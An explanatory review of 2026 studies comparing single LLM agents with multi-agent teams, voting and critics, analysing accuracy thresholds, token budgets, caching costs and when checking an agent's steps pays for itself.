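Kim and colleagues conclude that a team adds less when a single agent already does well, and that extra agents rarely help once the single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The number comes from a regression, a formula that they fitted to all 260 configurations. In this formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to:

0.040 - 0.236 × single-agent success

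Success is measured here in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at 0.17 standard deviations above average, which the paper converts to a success rate of about 45%.

The threshold correctly predicted the effect of a team in 15 of the 16 combinations of eight models and two coding benchmarks. This is encouraging, but each configuration had only 20 tasks, so a typical success rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

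The regression gives weaker support than the conclusion suggests. Configurations on the same benchmark aren't independent evidence, and there were only six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, single-agent success remained a significant predictor on its own. But that term is positive, so it shows only that systems do better on tasks that a single agent also does well on. The threshold depends on the -0.236 term, which describes how single-agent success changes the value of extra agents. Kim and colleagues treat that term as a directional pattern, not a confirmed effect. The 0.040 estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.074 to 0.155, so the true turning point could be well above or below 45%.

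The journal abstract describes the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle, and results on two benchmarks support this. On Workbench, peers in debate improved on the single agent by 5.6%, even though the single agent's success rate was well above the threshold. On Terminal-Bench, the single agent's success rate was well below the threshold, but adding a coordinator still worsened performance. A low success rate leaves room for a team to help, but the team also has to suit the task.

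The threshold applies to success on whole tasks, so an agent that gets 95% of steps right can still fall below it. Without recovery, it completes only 8% of 50-step chains. If it recovers from errors at a rate of 0.2 per step, it ends 80% of them correctly and is well past the threshold. A developer would therefore need to measure success on complete tasks first.

Kim and colleagues also report that their formula picks the best of the five arrangements for 87% of configurations left out of the fitting, compared with 20% for a random choice. Those configurations came from the same benchmarks used in the fitting, though the researchers call them "unseen tasks" in a post on Google's research blog about the first 180 configurations. They acknowledge in the preprint that predicting success rates on a new benchmark is much harder.

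### Where the factor of 17.2 comes from

According to the same post, independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents with a coordinator. The post defines amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result. If these figures were right, they would be a strong argument for checking agents' work.

But the figure can't be a ratio of final error rates. In the preprint's summary, the single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed every time would have failed only 1.87 times as often. The independent team failed on 63.0%, or 1.18 times as often. Kim and colleagues put the ratios of final error rates at about 1.1 to 1.3.

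The preprint defines the larger figures as an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in execution records. This is hard to interpret because the independent team had the highest amplification factor, yet its agents never communicated and so had no coordination failures under the preprint's own classification of errors.

Neither figure tells us anything about voting, because the independent team never took a vote.

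The preprint and the journal abstract also report different results for amplification, but the results are for separate terms in the same regression. In the preprint, the term for amplification by itself, which tests whether teams with more amplification do worse in general, was not significant (p = 0.658). The abstract reports a significant effect of "baseline-scaled error amplification" (p = 0.030), which tests whether those teams do worse where the single agent is strong.

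The second effect is also doubtful. The regression tested 19 terms, and this one was not among the three that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Kim and colleagues also gave amplification a single value for each of the five arrangements and used it on every benchmark, so the regression can hardly separate its effect from those of other differences between the arrangements. A formula with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in held-out configurations, and adding all the coordination measures raised this to 37.3%.

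Kim and colleagues have better evidence that checking helps. Factual errors fell by 22.7% on average in teams with a coordinator or peer debate, and rose by 4.6% in the independent team. But the teams that checked also took more than twice as many turns, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of checking either.

### Equal budgets of thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking Token*, controlled a narrower quantity, the number of thinking tokens. These make up the text that a model writes while reasoning, not counting the prompt or the final answer. A single agent received the whole budget for one call, and each team divided the same budget among its members.

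Tran and Kiela used questions from two sets, FRAMES and MuSiQue, which require linking several facts to reach a short answer. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, workers took the steps in order and a final agent combined their results. Tran and Kiela treat this team as the closest equivalent of a single agent. They also tried parallel subtasks, specialised roles such as a fact extractor and a skeptic, a debate, and an ensemble in which a judge picked one of several separate answers.

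The table gives average accuracy over the four models and both sets of questions.

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
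| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single agent had the best average at every budget except 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. It also used far fewer of the allowed tokens than the teams did, which makes the result stronger under the one-sided rule. But its lead over debate and the ensemble almost vanished as the budget grew. Perhaps those teams did badly at 1,000 tokens mainly because each agent had only a fraction of them. The sequential team never caught up, so passing work from agent to agent seems to have done more lasting harm.

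Debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It beat the single agent on MuSiQue at every budget from 500 tokens up, scoring 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000. When Tran and Kiela asked the single agent to consider different readings of the question before answering, it reached 45.5%, which closed most of the gap. They warn that Google's service reports and limits Gemini's thinking only approximately, and that a team's many calls can produce more thinking under the same nominal budget.

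With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single agent and the sequential team both answered 265 of 1,175 MuSiQue questions correctly. Only the single agent was right on another 124, and only the team on another 72. Choosing the right answer whenever either gave one would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent alone. The team explored about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. But in 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the team had written the right answer in its reasoning and then given a different one.

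### What the data processing inequality rules out

Tran and Kiela explain their result with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M a message that one agent writes from C for another. Then:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Rewriting can lose information about the answer but can't add any. In the heat-pump example, C could be the annual report and M the analyst's summary.

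The single agent can provably do at least as well, because someone with the report could write the same summary by the same method and then draw the same conclusion as a reader of the summary. The best possible reader of the report must therefore be at least as accurate as the best possible reader of the summary.

This is a good argument against pipelines that pass on only summaries. It applies directly to the reviewer in Singh and Pawar's pipeline, which checked Boeing's costs without the company's filing. It doesn't apply to a critic that reads both the filing and the draft. The draft tells this critic nothing about the true cost that isn't already in the filing, but the critic hasn't lost anything either:

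I(Y; C, M) = I(Y; C)

The inequality therefore gives neither the critic nor the first agent an advantage. A critic with a search tool may even have more information than the first agent, because its search results need not come from C.

The theorem also assumes the best possible reader, and language models fall well short of that. An agent that copies 40,800 as 48,000 had all the information it needed. Three voters with the same report have no more information than one, but if their errors are independent, a majority vote cuts the error rate from 5% to 0.7%. This doesn't violate the theorem, because a perfect reader would have made no errors. A single agent could get a similar benefit by rereading the report.

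Sajjadi Mohammadabadi likewise argues that only experiments, not the theorem, can rank a debate against a vote with the same number of tokens. In the Llama debate, all agents saw the same multiple-choice questions. The debate scored 56.7%, about 1.5 points below the estimate for a vote with equal compute, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 6.5 points below to 3.5 above. More worryingly, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer on 16.4% of questions after debating, compared with 2.4% when they answered separately.

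Communication can add information if agents start with different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a puzzle about choosing among four candidates. All five agents saw facts that favoured the wrong one, and each also saw some of the facts that favoured the right one. Debate led to the right choice 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote that used nearly the same number of tokens. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time, and a single call that included all the facts was right 92.5% of the time. If the evidence fits into one context, giving it all to a single call can work far better than having agents share it.

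Tran and Kiela acknowledge that their argument assumes an agent that makes perfect use of its context. To test an agent that uses its context less well, they corrupted the text given to Qwen3-30B. With 30% of the tokens replaced by random ones, the single agent still did better than the sequential team. With 70% replaced, the team did clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences made both perform worse, but the single agent still did better than the team.

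### Tasks too long for one context

A long chain can have a similar effect without deliberate corruption, because the agent has to find what it needs in an ever longer history. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) weigh this problem against the information lost when one agent hands over to another.

Suppose that every earlier step in the context raises the risk of failure at the current step by g. The single agent's extra risk is 0 at step 1, g at step 2, 2g at step 3 and so on, or about g × L(L - 1)/2 over L steps. A team that starts a fresh agent at every step avoids this but pays a cost h at each of its L - 1 handoffs. The team is better when:

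L > 2h / g

In one of their illustrations, g is 0.2 percentage points and h is 2.15, so the team outperforms the single agent at 22 steps or more. If g is zero, handoffs bring no gain to offset their losses and the single agent always does better, as Tran and Kiela concluded.

Anchan and Sen tested this with a task much like the 50-step chain. The model gpt-oss-20b had to keep a ledger's exact balance, with one transaction per step. Some transactions cancelled or released an earlier amount and gave only its reference number, so the model had to remember or look up the amount. The single agent kept the whole conversation. In the other system, a fresh agent took over every five transactions and started from a short note by the previous agent.

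| Transactions | Right final balance, single agent | Right final balance, fresh agents | Tokens written, single agent | Tokens written, fresh agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% | 806 | 1,611 |
| 50 | 4% | 18% | 2,873 | 4,797 |
| 100 | 0% | 10% | 10,046 | 10,195 |

The fresh agents wrote more at 20 and 50 transactions, so those wins are somewhat doubtful under the one-sided rule. At 100 transactions, the two systems wrote almost the same amount and the single agent read about ten times as much, so the team's win there is fair. The single agent's error rate per step rose from 2.7% with less than 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with more than 36,000. The longer history and self-conditioning on earlier mistakes could both have contributed.

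In this experiment, one model wrote notes for a fresh copy of itself, and no agent voted or criticised another's work. A single agent that regularly summarised its history and cleared its context would be doing much the same. The result is therefore stronger evidence for keeping contexts short, as MAKER does, than for having several opinions.

#### A team designed by experts

Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the largest gain for a team in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, though they are otherwise sceptical of teams. They compared six programs that design teams automatically with a majority vote of five answers from one model. The vote usually matched or beat the teams, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was a set of very hard maths questions, on which some teams beat the vote with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

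They then built a task suited to a team. Each problem contained a month of share prices for several companies and a list of investors' trades. The goal was to identify which investor could have reached a given profit first or last. In a team the researchers designed themselves, one agent worked out the structure of the problem. For each investor, another agent extracted the relevant prices and a third did the calculations. Ordinary code ran the agents in parallel and compared the results.

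In the results Anchan and Sen quote, GPT-5 scored 57.0% with a vote of five, which cost $478, and 96.5% in the expert team, which cost $555. Spending another 16% on votes would be very unlikely to close a gap of nearly 40 points. GPT-4o improved only from 22.1% to 22.6%, probably because it couldn't do the individual parts reliably.

This shows that a good team can be well worth the resources it uses, but the experts knew the structure of every problem in advance, and their code handled the final comparison. A single agent with the same code and extracts might have done much better than 57%. The automatic designers lacked this knowledge, and none consistently found a comparable design.

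### Critics and planners on the same budget

Neither of those teams had a critic. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) tested a team with a planner, an executor that acts, and a critic that steps in when progress stalls. All three used the same 7-billion-parameter model. A program improved the prompts for the team and for a single agent, with the same total number of calls for each.

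On 134 household tasks in a text world, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%. The team solved nine tasks that the single agent failed and failed seven that the single agent solved, a difference that could easily be chance. The team also made 1.8 times as many calls per task. On a shopping benchmark, the team scored 0.185 and the single agent 0.245, but this difference wasn't significant either.

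The team did no better than the single agent even when the researchers gave it two to three times as many calls. This suggests that a small model gains little from criticising its own work in a separate role. A stronger critic, or one with its own source of information, might do better. At equal compute, the budget may also have limited the team, since it had to divide among three prompts the calls that the single agent used to improve one. The search found no useful prompt for the planner or the critic and left both empty.

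Workflows that make the same number of calls can still use very different amounts of compute. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) compared four ways of organising GPT-5.5 on 398 research-level problems in theoretical computer science, with the same number of calls and the same external verifier. Over five runs, a workflow in which agents planned their own division of the work solved 101 problems, while one in which they discussed the problem without dividing the work solved 84. But the planning workflow used about nine times as many output tokens and about five times as many input tokens. With that many tokens, the discussion workflow could have made many more attempts.

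Other results are also mixed. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) tested seven single- and multi-agent arrangements of GPT-4.1 on ten benchmarks and found gains on some tasks and losses on others. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone.

Most of these comparisons used models from 2025, and better models could change the balance in either direction. Anchan and Sen expect single agents to improve relative to teams as models handle long contexts better. If g in their illustration fell to a tenth of its value, fresh agents would start to outperform a single agent at about 200 steps instead of 22. But developers also give better models longer tasks, and a project like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes far more than 200 steps.

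## The cost of checking in tokens and time

Voting adds more calls to a chain than a critic does, but less delay. The extra tokens and time depend on how often the program repeats a step and how much text the agents reread.

### Calls and waiting time in the 50-step chain

Voting with a lead of three takes about 3.3 replies per step, or 167 for the 50-step chain. The program can request the first three replies together, which is enough on 86% of steps, and then request two more at a time if those don't settle the vote. This takes an average of 1.17 rounds per step, or about 58 for the whole chain, compared with 50 for a single agent.

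However, each round lasts as long as its slowest reply. Suppose that nine replies in ten take 10 seconds and the tenth takes a minute. A single agent then averages 15 seconds per step and finishes in 12.5 minutes. The slowest of three replies takes 23.6 seconds on average, and with the extra rounds the voters need about 22 minutes. A developer could request five replies and count the first three to arrive, which would shorten the first round to about 10 seconds but add two calls per step. This makes sense only if slow replies are no more accurate than fast ones. In MAKER's trials, the longest replies were much less accurate.

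A critic that catches 80% of errors (d = 0.8) and rejects 10% of right results (f = 0.1) rejects 13.5% of all results. Each step therefore takes 1.16 attempts on average, and each attempt needs one worker call and one critic call. That makes 2.3 calls per step and 116 for the chain, about 30% fewer than voting. But the calls run one after another, so with a critic as slow as the worker the chain takes 29 minutes. A critic that answered in a fifth of the time would reduce this to about 17 minutes.

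The program can also start the next step while the critic is still reading the last one. If the critic accepts, the chain loses no time. If it rejects, the program discards the work on the next step and goes back. With an equally slow critic, this cuts the wait from 116 rounds to about 67 and wastes only about eight calls. Starting early is safe only for steps the agent can undo, so an agent shouldn't pay an invoice while the critic is still reading it.

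Checks look more efficient when the comparison includes failed chains. The unchecked chain succeeds 8% of the time, so it takes about 650 calls per correct result. The chain with a critic takes about 207, and the chain with voting takes 168. These figures assume that someone can tell which chains ended correctly and that a chain never recovers from an error. An agent with a recovery rate of 0.2 ends 80% of its chains correctly and takes about 62 calls per correct result, fewer than the chain with a critic or the chain with voting.

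### How rereading adds to the bill

Providers usually charge for the tokens a model reads as well as the ones it writes, and an agent with a long history reads far more than it writes. Suppose that the task description has 2,000 tokens and each step adds 500 tokens of the agent's own text. A single agent that rereads everything at each of 50 steps reads:

50 × 2,000 + 500 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 712,500 tokens

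It writes only 25,000 tokens. The sum in brackets grows with the square of the number of steps, so a chain of 100 steps would require reading nearly four times as many tokens.

Caching reduces this cost. The provider stores the part of the history that the model has already processed and charges less to reuse it. The table assumes that a newly read token costs a fifth as much as a written one and ten times as much as a cached one, and that the critic writes 500 tokens per check. All costs are relative to that of a single agent without a cache.

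| Arrangement | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost without cache | Cost with cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, full history | 50 | 0.71 million | 25,000 | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| Voters, full history | 167 | 2.37 million | 83,000 | 3.3 | 0.81 |
| Voters, task and latest result only | 167 | 0.42 million | 83,000 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| Worker and critic, full history | 116 | 1.68 million | 58,000 | 2.3 | 0.61 |

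Voters with short contexts cost no more than one agent that keeps rereading its history when there is no cache, but about 2.4 times as much when there is one, because nearly everything the single agent reads is repeated text. A developer therefore can't estimate the cost of voting from the number of voters alone.

Caching makes just as large a difference in practice. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many extra tokens it took to ask the model Gemma-4-31B whether its own latest action was right. If the model had to reread its context, the question took 7,559 extra tokens per step, about as many as the step itself. With the context cached, it took 33.

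### What working systems spend

Anthropic published figures for its multi-agent research system in 2025. In the passage Willison quotes, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4, with helpers running Claude Sonnet 4, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. Single agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat and teams of agents about 15 times as many, so a team used a little under four times as many as a single agent. The team's tokens went mainly to searching in parallel, so the figure doesn't measure how many tokens voting or criticism uses.

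In January 2026, Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reported that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, because agents duplicate one another's context, exchange messages and write summaries for each handoff. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Kim and colleagues found overheads of 58% to 515%, a lower but overlapping range, though they counted turns rather than tokens.

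Running agents in parallel doesn't always save time. The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* reports that running helper agents in parallel cut the time Anthropic's research system took on complex questions by as much as 90%. But according to Anthropic, teams of agents often take longer than a single agent because they do much more work. These claims can both be true if the 90% figure compares helpers running in parallel with the same helpers running one at a time.

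Anthropic's guide still recommends using a separate checking agent that only tests finished work. This agent needs the work and the criteria for judging it, but not the history of how it was produced, so its context can be short. Its most common fault is declaring success after running one or two tests, so the guide advises telling it explicitly to run the whole suite. By October 2026, Anthropic was also advising developers that using fewer helper agents could improve quality while reducing cost and latency.

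#### A stronger model on call

In a cheaper kind of team, a small model does the work and consults a larger one only for decisions it can't make. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* reports that with Claude Opus as its adviser, Claude Sonnet scored 2.7 percentage points higher on a software benchmark than it did alone. Each task also cost 11.9% less, presumably because the advice saved Sonnet enough wasted steps to more than cover the cost of consulting Opus.

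Advice from a more expensive model may not pay for itself. SuperDataScience reports Anthropic's figures for SWE-bench Pro, a harder software benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5 alone solved about 75% of the tasks at 75 cents per task. With Claude Fable 5 as an adviser, consulted about once per task, it solved 84% at $1.40 per task, so each additional solved task cost about $7. Fable 5 alone solved 92% at a little over $2 per task.

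Delegation saved more in another test reported by The Decoder. Fable 5 planned web research and Sonnet 5 carried it out, and together they reached 96% of Fable 5's score at 46% of the cost.

### Which votes to check

A developer who can't check every case might check only the close votes. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni (2026) calculates when this works, using nine imaginary workers who vote yes or no. Each is normally wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. In 10% of cases they all rely on the same bad evidence, and each is then wrong 80% of the time. A verifier that is wrong 2% of the time can overrule the majority, but it can check only about a quarter of the cases.

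The table shows how often the final verdict is wrong under different ways of choosing those cases. Close votes are 5–4 and 6–3. In the last column, the votes where a check is expected to remove the most error come first.

| Workers' error rate when they share bad evidence | No checks | Close votes | Random votes | Votes with the largest expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.57% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
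| 90% | 11.75% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

With 80%, the majority is wrong on 26% of 5–4 votes, 11% of 6–3 votes and 10% of unanimous votes, so the closest votes are the best to check. With 90%, bad evidence more often misleads all nine workers, and the majority is wrong on 24% of unanimous votes, 21% of 5–4 votes and only 4% of 6–3 votes. Checking close votes is then worse than checking votes at random, because more than two-thirds of the checks go to 6–3 votes. The best policy is to check unanimous votes first and then 5–4 votes.

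The verifier must also have better evidence than the workers. If it is always wrong when the workers share bad evidence, checking every vote gives an error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than no checks. If the workers never share bad evidence, checking only the 5–4 votes, which are about 8% of cases, reduces the error rate from 1.96% to 0.47%.

These calculations use hypothetical workers, so a developer would still have to find out which case applies. Krishnamaneni suggests labelling a sample of votes at every margin. Kohli's nine judges seem closer to the first case, since they were wrong much more often on split items than on unanimous ones.

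In the 50-step chain, three voters split on about 14% of steps. Using a critic only on those steps would reduce the number of checks from 50 to about seven. These checks would cover 98% of the wrong majorities if the voters' errors were independent. If one in five of each voter's errors were shared by all three, about two-thirds of the wrong majorities would be unanimous and so would go unchecked.

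#### When the check is only one more vote

Krishnamaneni's verifier can overrule all nine workers. A check that replaces only one vote has much less power. Shu proves that in a panel of odd size, such a check can change the result only if the majority won by a single vote.

A single vote could change the verdict on 16.2% of the programs that Shu's seven judges assessed. Replacing a randomly chosen judge's vote with the result of a partial test raised accuracy on those programs by 11.2 percentage points and had no effect on the others. Skipping the tests on the other 84% would therefore change no verdicts. Running only 2% of each program's tests gave a gain of 11.1 points, nearly as much as the 11.8 points from running 80%.

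Skipping tests saves less than this suggests, because seven models still have to read every program and the tests needed few resources. It also leaves most of the panel's errors uncorrected, because at least five of the seven judges had agreed on them. A developer with a reliable external check would do better to let it overrule the panel.

### Calling for help when the agent is unsure

A single agent has no vote margin, but its uncertainty might show when to call a critic. Li and colleagues tested this with Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B on simulated phone-app tasks, text-based household tasks and online shopping tasks. In each of 1,864 runs, they intervened separately at every step except the last and let the agent continue to the end, which gave about 82,000 alternative endings.

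Four kinds of help were tried at each step. A critic could inspect a copy of the environment and suggest a correction, the agent could reflect on its own progress, a stronger model could choose the next action, or the agent could receive advice based on notes about past failures.

Uncertainty was fairly good at identifying runs that would fail. Given one failed and one successful run on the app tasks, a classifier combining 14 measures of uncertainty picked out the failed one up to 73% of the time. But no single measure reliably found the step where help would work. Even the best measure's ranking of a run's steps typically had a correlation of only 0.15 with their ranking by how much help at each step actually benefited the run. Looking for the first error didn't help much either, because in runs that could still be saved it tended to come in the last third, while help was most useful in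 the middle.

Intervening can't improve a run that would have succeeded anyway, and it can also do harm. Intervening at a random step lowered the average score of Qwen's successful app runs by as much as 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Li and colleagues therefore trained a monitor on the measured outcomes, with a limit on how many successful runs it was likely to disturb. It raised scores by 7.8 points on average across 12 settings and beat the best existing method by 2.9 points on average. On the app tasks, intervening in every run lowered Qwen's score by 9.9 points.

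This is good evidence for choosing when to intervene but weaker evidence for critics. The monitor raised Gemma's scores by 4.5 to 10.7 points when it used the notes on past failures, but by 0.2 to 5.6 points when it used the critic instead. Part of the benefit also came from having a second attempt. In the setting with Gemma's largest gain, restarting from the same step accounted for about half of it.

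The critic's own call used about 6,300 tokens with Gemma and 20,100 with Qwen, or 10.5% and 18.8% of the tokens used in an intervention. The agent used the rest on the extra steps it then took. Avoiding a needless intervention would therefore save many more tokens than shortening the critic's call.

The monitor has practical limits too. It needs the probabilities the agent assigns to its tokens, which companies with closed models often don't provide. Asking the agent to rate its confidence is a poor substitute, because Gemma reported complete confidence at 86% of its steps. To train the monitor, Li and colleagues also had to rerun the agent from every step, and a developer would have to repeat this for each new agent and kind of task.

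### Small critics for large agents

The price of running the critic matters more when the critic is much larger than the agent. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to criticise the coding agent Qwen3-32B on 500 real software problems. The share of problems solved rose from 8.8% to 26.8%, but the cost per problem rose from 5 to 28 cents.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to do the same job. After every five or ten steps, the critic reads the run so far and checks it for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a failed command. It then gives a sentence or two of general guidance. They did not want it to write commands or code, because a critic smaller than the agent would probably get them wrong.

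In the first stage of training, the small models learned to imitate critiques by Opus. Afterwards, only 29% of the student model's critiques in a sample were both correct and specific, compared with 67% of Opus's. In the second stage, the 4-billion-parameter critic wrote ten critiques of the same run, Opus chose the best and the worst, and the critic learned to prefer the best to the worst.

For each of six coding agents, the best trained critic raised the share of problems solved by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. Untrained critics were much less useful, and one lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 20.4% to 16.8%.

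Adding a critic sometimes made the system cheaper. Qwen3-Next-80B solved 20.0% of problems alone, at 8 cents each. With the trained 8-billion-parameter critic, it solved 25.2% at 3 cents each, because it wasted fewer steps. Qwen3-32B cost about 57 cents per solved problem alone, $1.04 with Opus as critic, and less than 30 cents with the trained critic. However, it solved only about half as many problems with the trained critic as with Opus.

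Some of the gain probably has little to do with criticism. After step 100 of 150, the system also reminded agents with a critic to submit their work, while agents without one received no guidance. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a solution in 36.0% of its runs alone and in 83.4% with the 8-billion-parameter critic. Gandhi and colleagues also reported results for whichever interval, five steps or ten, worked better, which slightly overstates the critics' benefit. An agent that received only the reminder would have been a fairer baseline.

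### Criticism during training

Another way to save tokens and time is to use critics only during training. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had four models attempt customer-service and online-shopping tasks while an expert model reviewed every turn. For each wrong turn, the expert wrote a critique and a corrected action. The agent then learned to produce both, with its original mistake still in the context, and after training it worked without the expert.

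Agents that learned from critiques and corrections did better than those that learned only from corrections in all eight combinations of model and task, by 8.4 points on average. One combination gained 27.3 points, and the other seven gained 5.6 on average. The critiques seem to have mattered more than the corrections, because agents that learned only from critiques did better than those that learned only from corrections.

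The expert could see the correct actions and the grading criteria, which gave it a large advantage over a critic at run time. When the expert lacked this information, the trained agents succeeded 7.5 percentage points less often on average. A model with this information could even learn from its own critiques. Gemma 4 31B improved from 65.1% to 69.4% on customer service when it acted as both expert and student.

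Zeng and colleagues didn't compare their agents with agents that had a critic at run time, so they don't show how many checks such training can replace. But if training halved the per-step error rate of the 50-step chain to 2.5%, the chain would succeed 28% of the time instead of 8%, without any extra calls.

### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth making if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. Let L be the loss from an error that gets through, c the cost of one check, and R the cost of redoing a rejected step and checking it again. The check prevents a loss when the result is wrong and the critic notices. It causes extra work whenever the critic rejects a result, rightly or wrongly. It therefore pays when:

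e × d × L > c + (e × d + (1 - e) × f) × R

Suppose a step and a check cost 2 cents each, so R is 4 cents. In the 50-step chain, the critic catches an error on 4% of steps and rejects 13.5% of results. The right-hand side is 2 + 0.135 × 4 = 2.54 cents, so the check saves money if an error costs more than 2.54/0.04, or about 64 cents, which is the price of about 32 steps.

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends a critic where a wrong output costs more than another attempt. That threshold is far too low in this example, because the program checks every step but prevents a loss on only one step in 25.

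The right choice also depends on when the error would otherwise be found. If a free test at the end of the chain revealed the faulty step, the agent would have to redo everything from that step on. An error at step 10 would cost 82 cents and one at step 40 would cost 22 cents, so the critic would save money only on the first 19 steps. If nobody would notice the error until the heat-pump maker had built the factory, every step would be worth checking.

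Reliable steps need fewer checks. If an error costs $1, this critic pays for itself only on steps with an error rate above about 3%, so it might check how the agent read a confusing table but skip a simple division. With an error rate of one in 10,000, an error would have to cost about $300 to justify the check. Most of the money would then go to approving correct results, and nearly all the rejections would be false alarms.

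The formula assumes that a false alarm only wastes time. This critic raises false alarms on 9.5% of steps. If more than about 42% of these false alarms led the agent to replace a right result with a wrong one, the critic would cause more errors than it prevented, and it would not be worth using however large the loss from an error.
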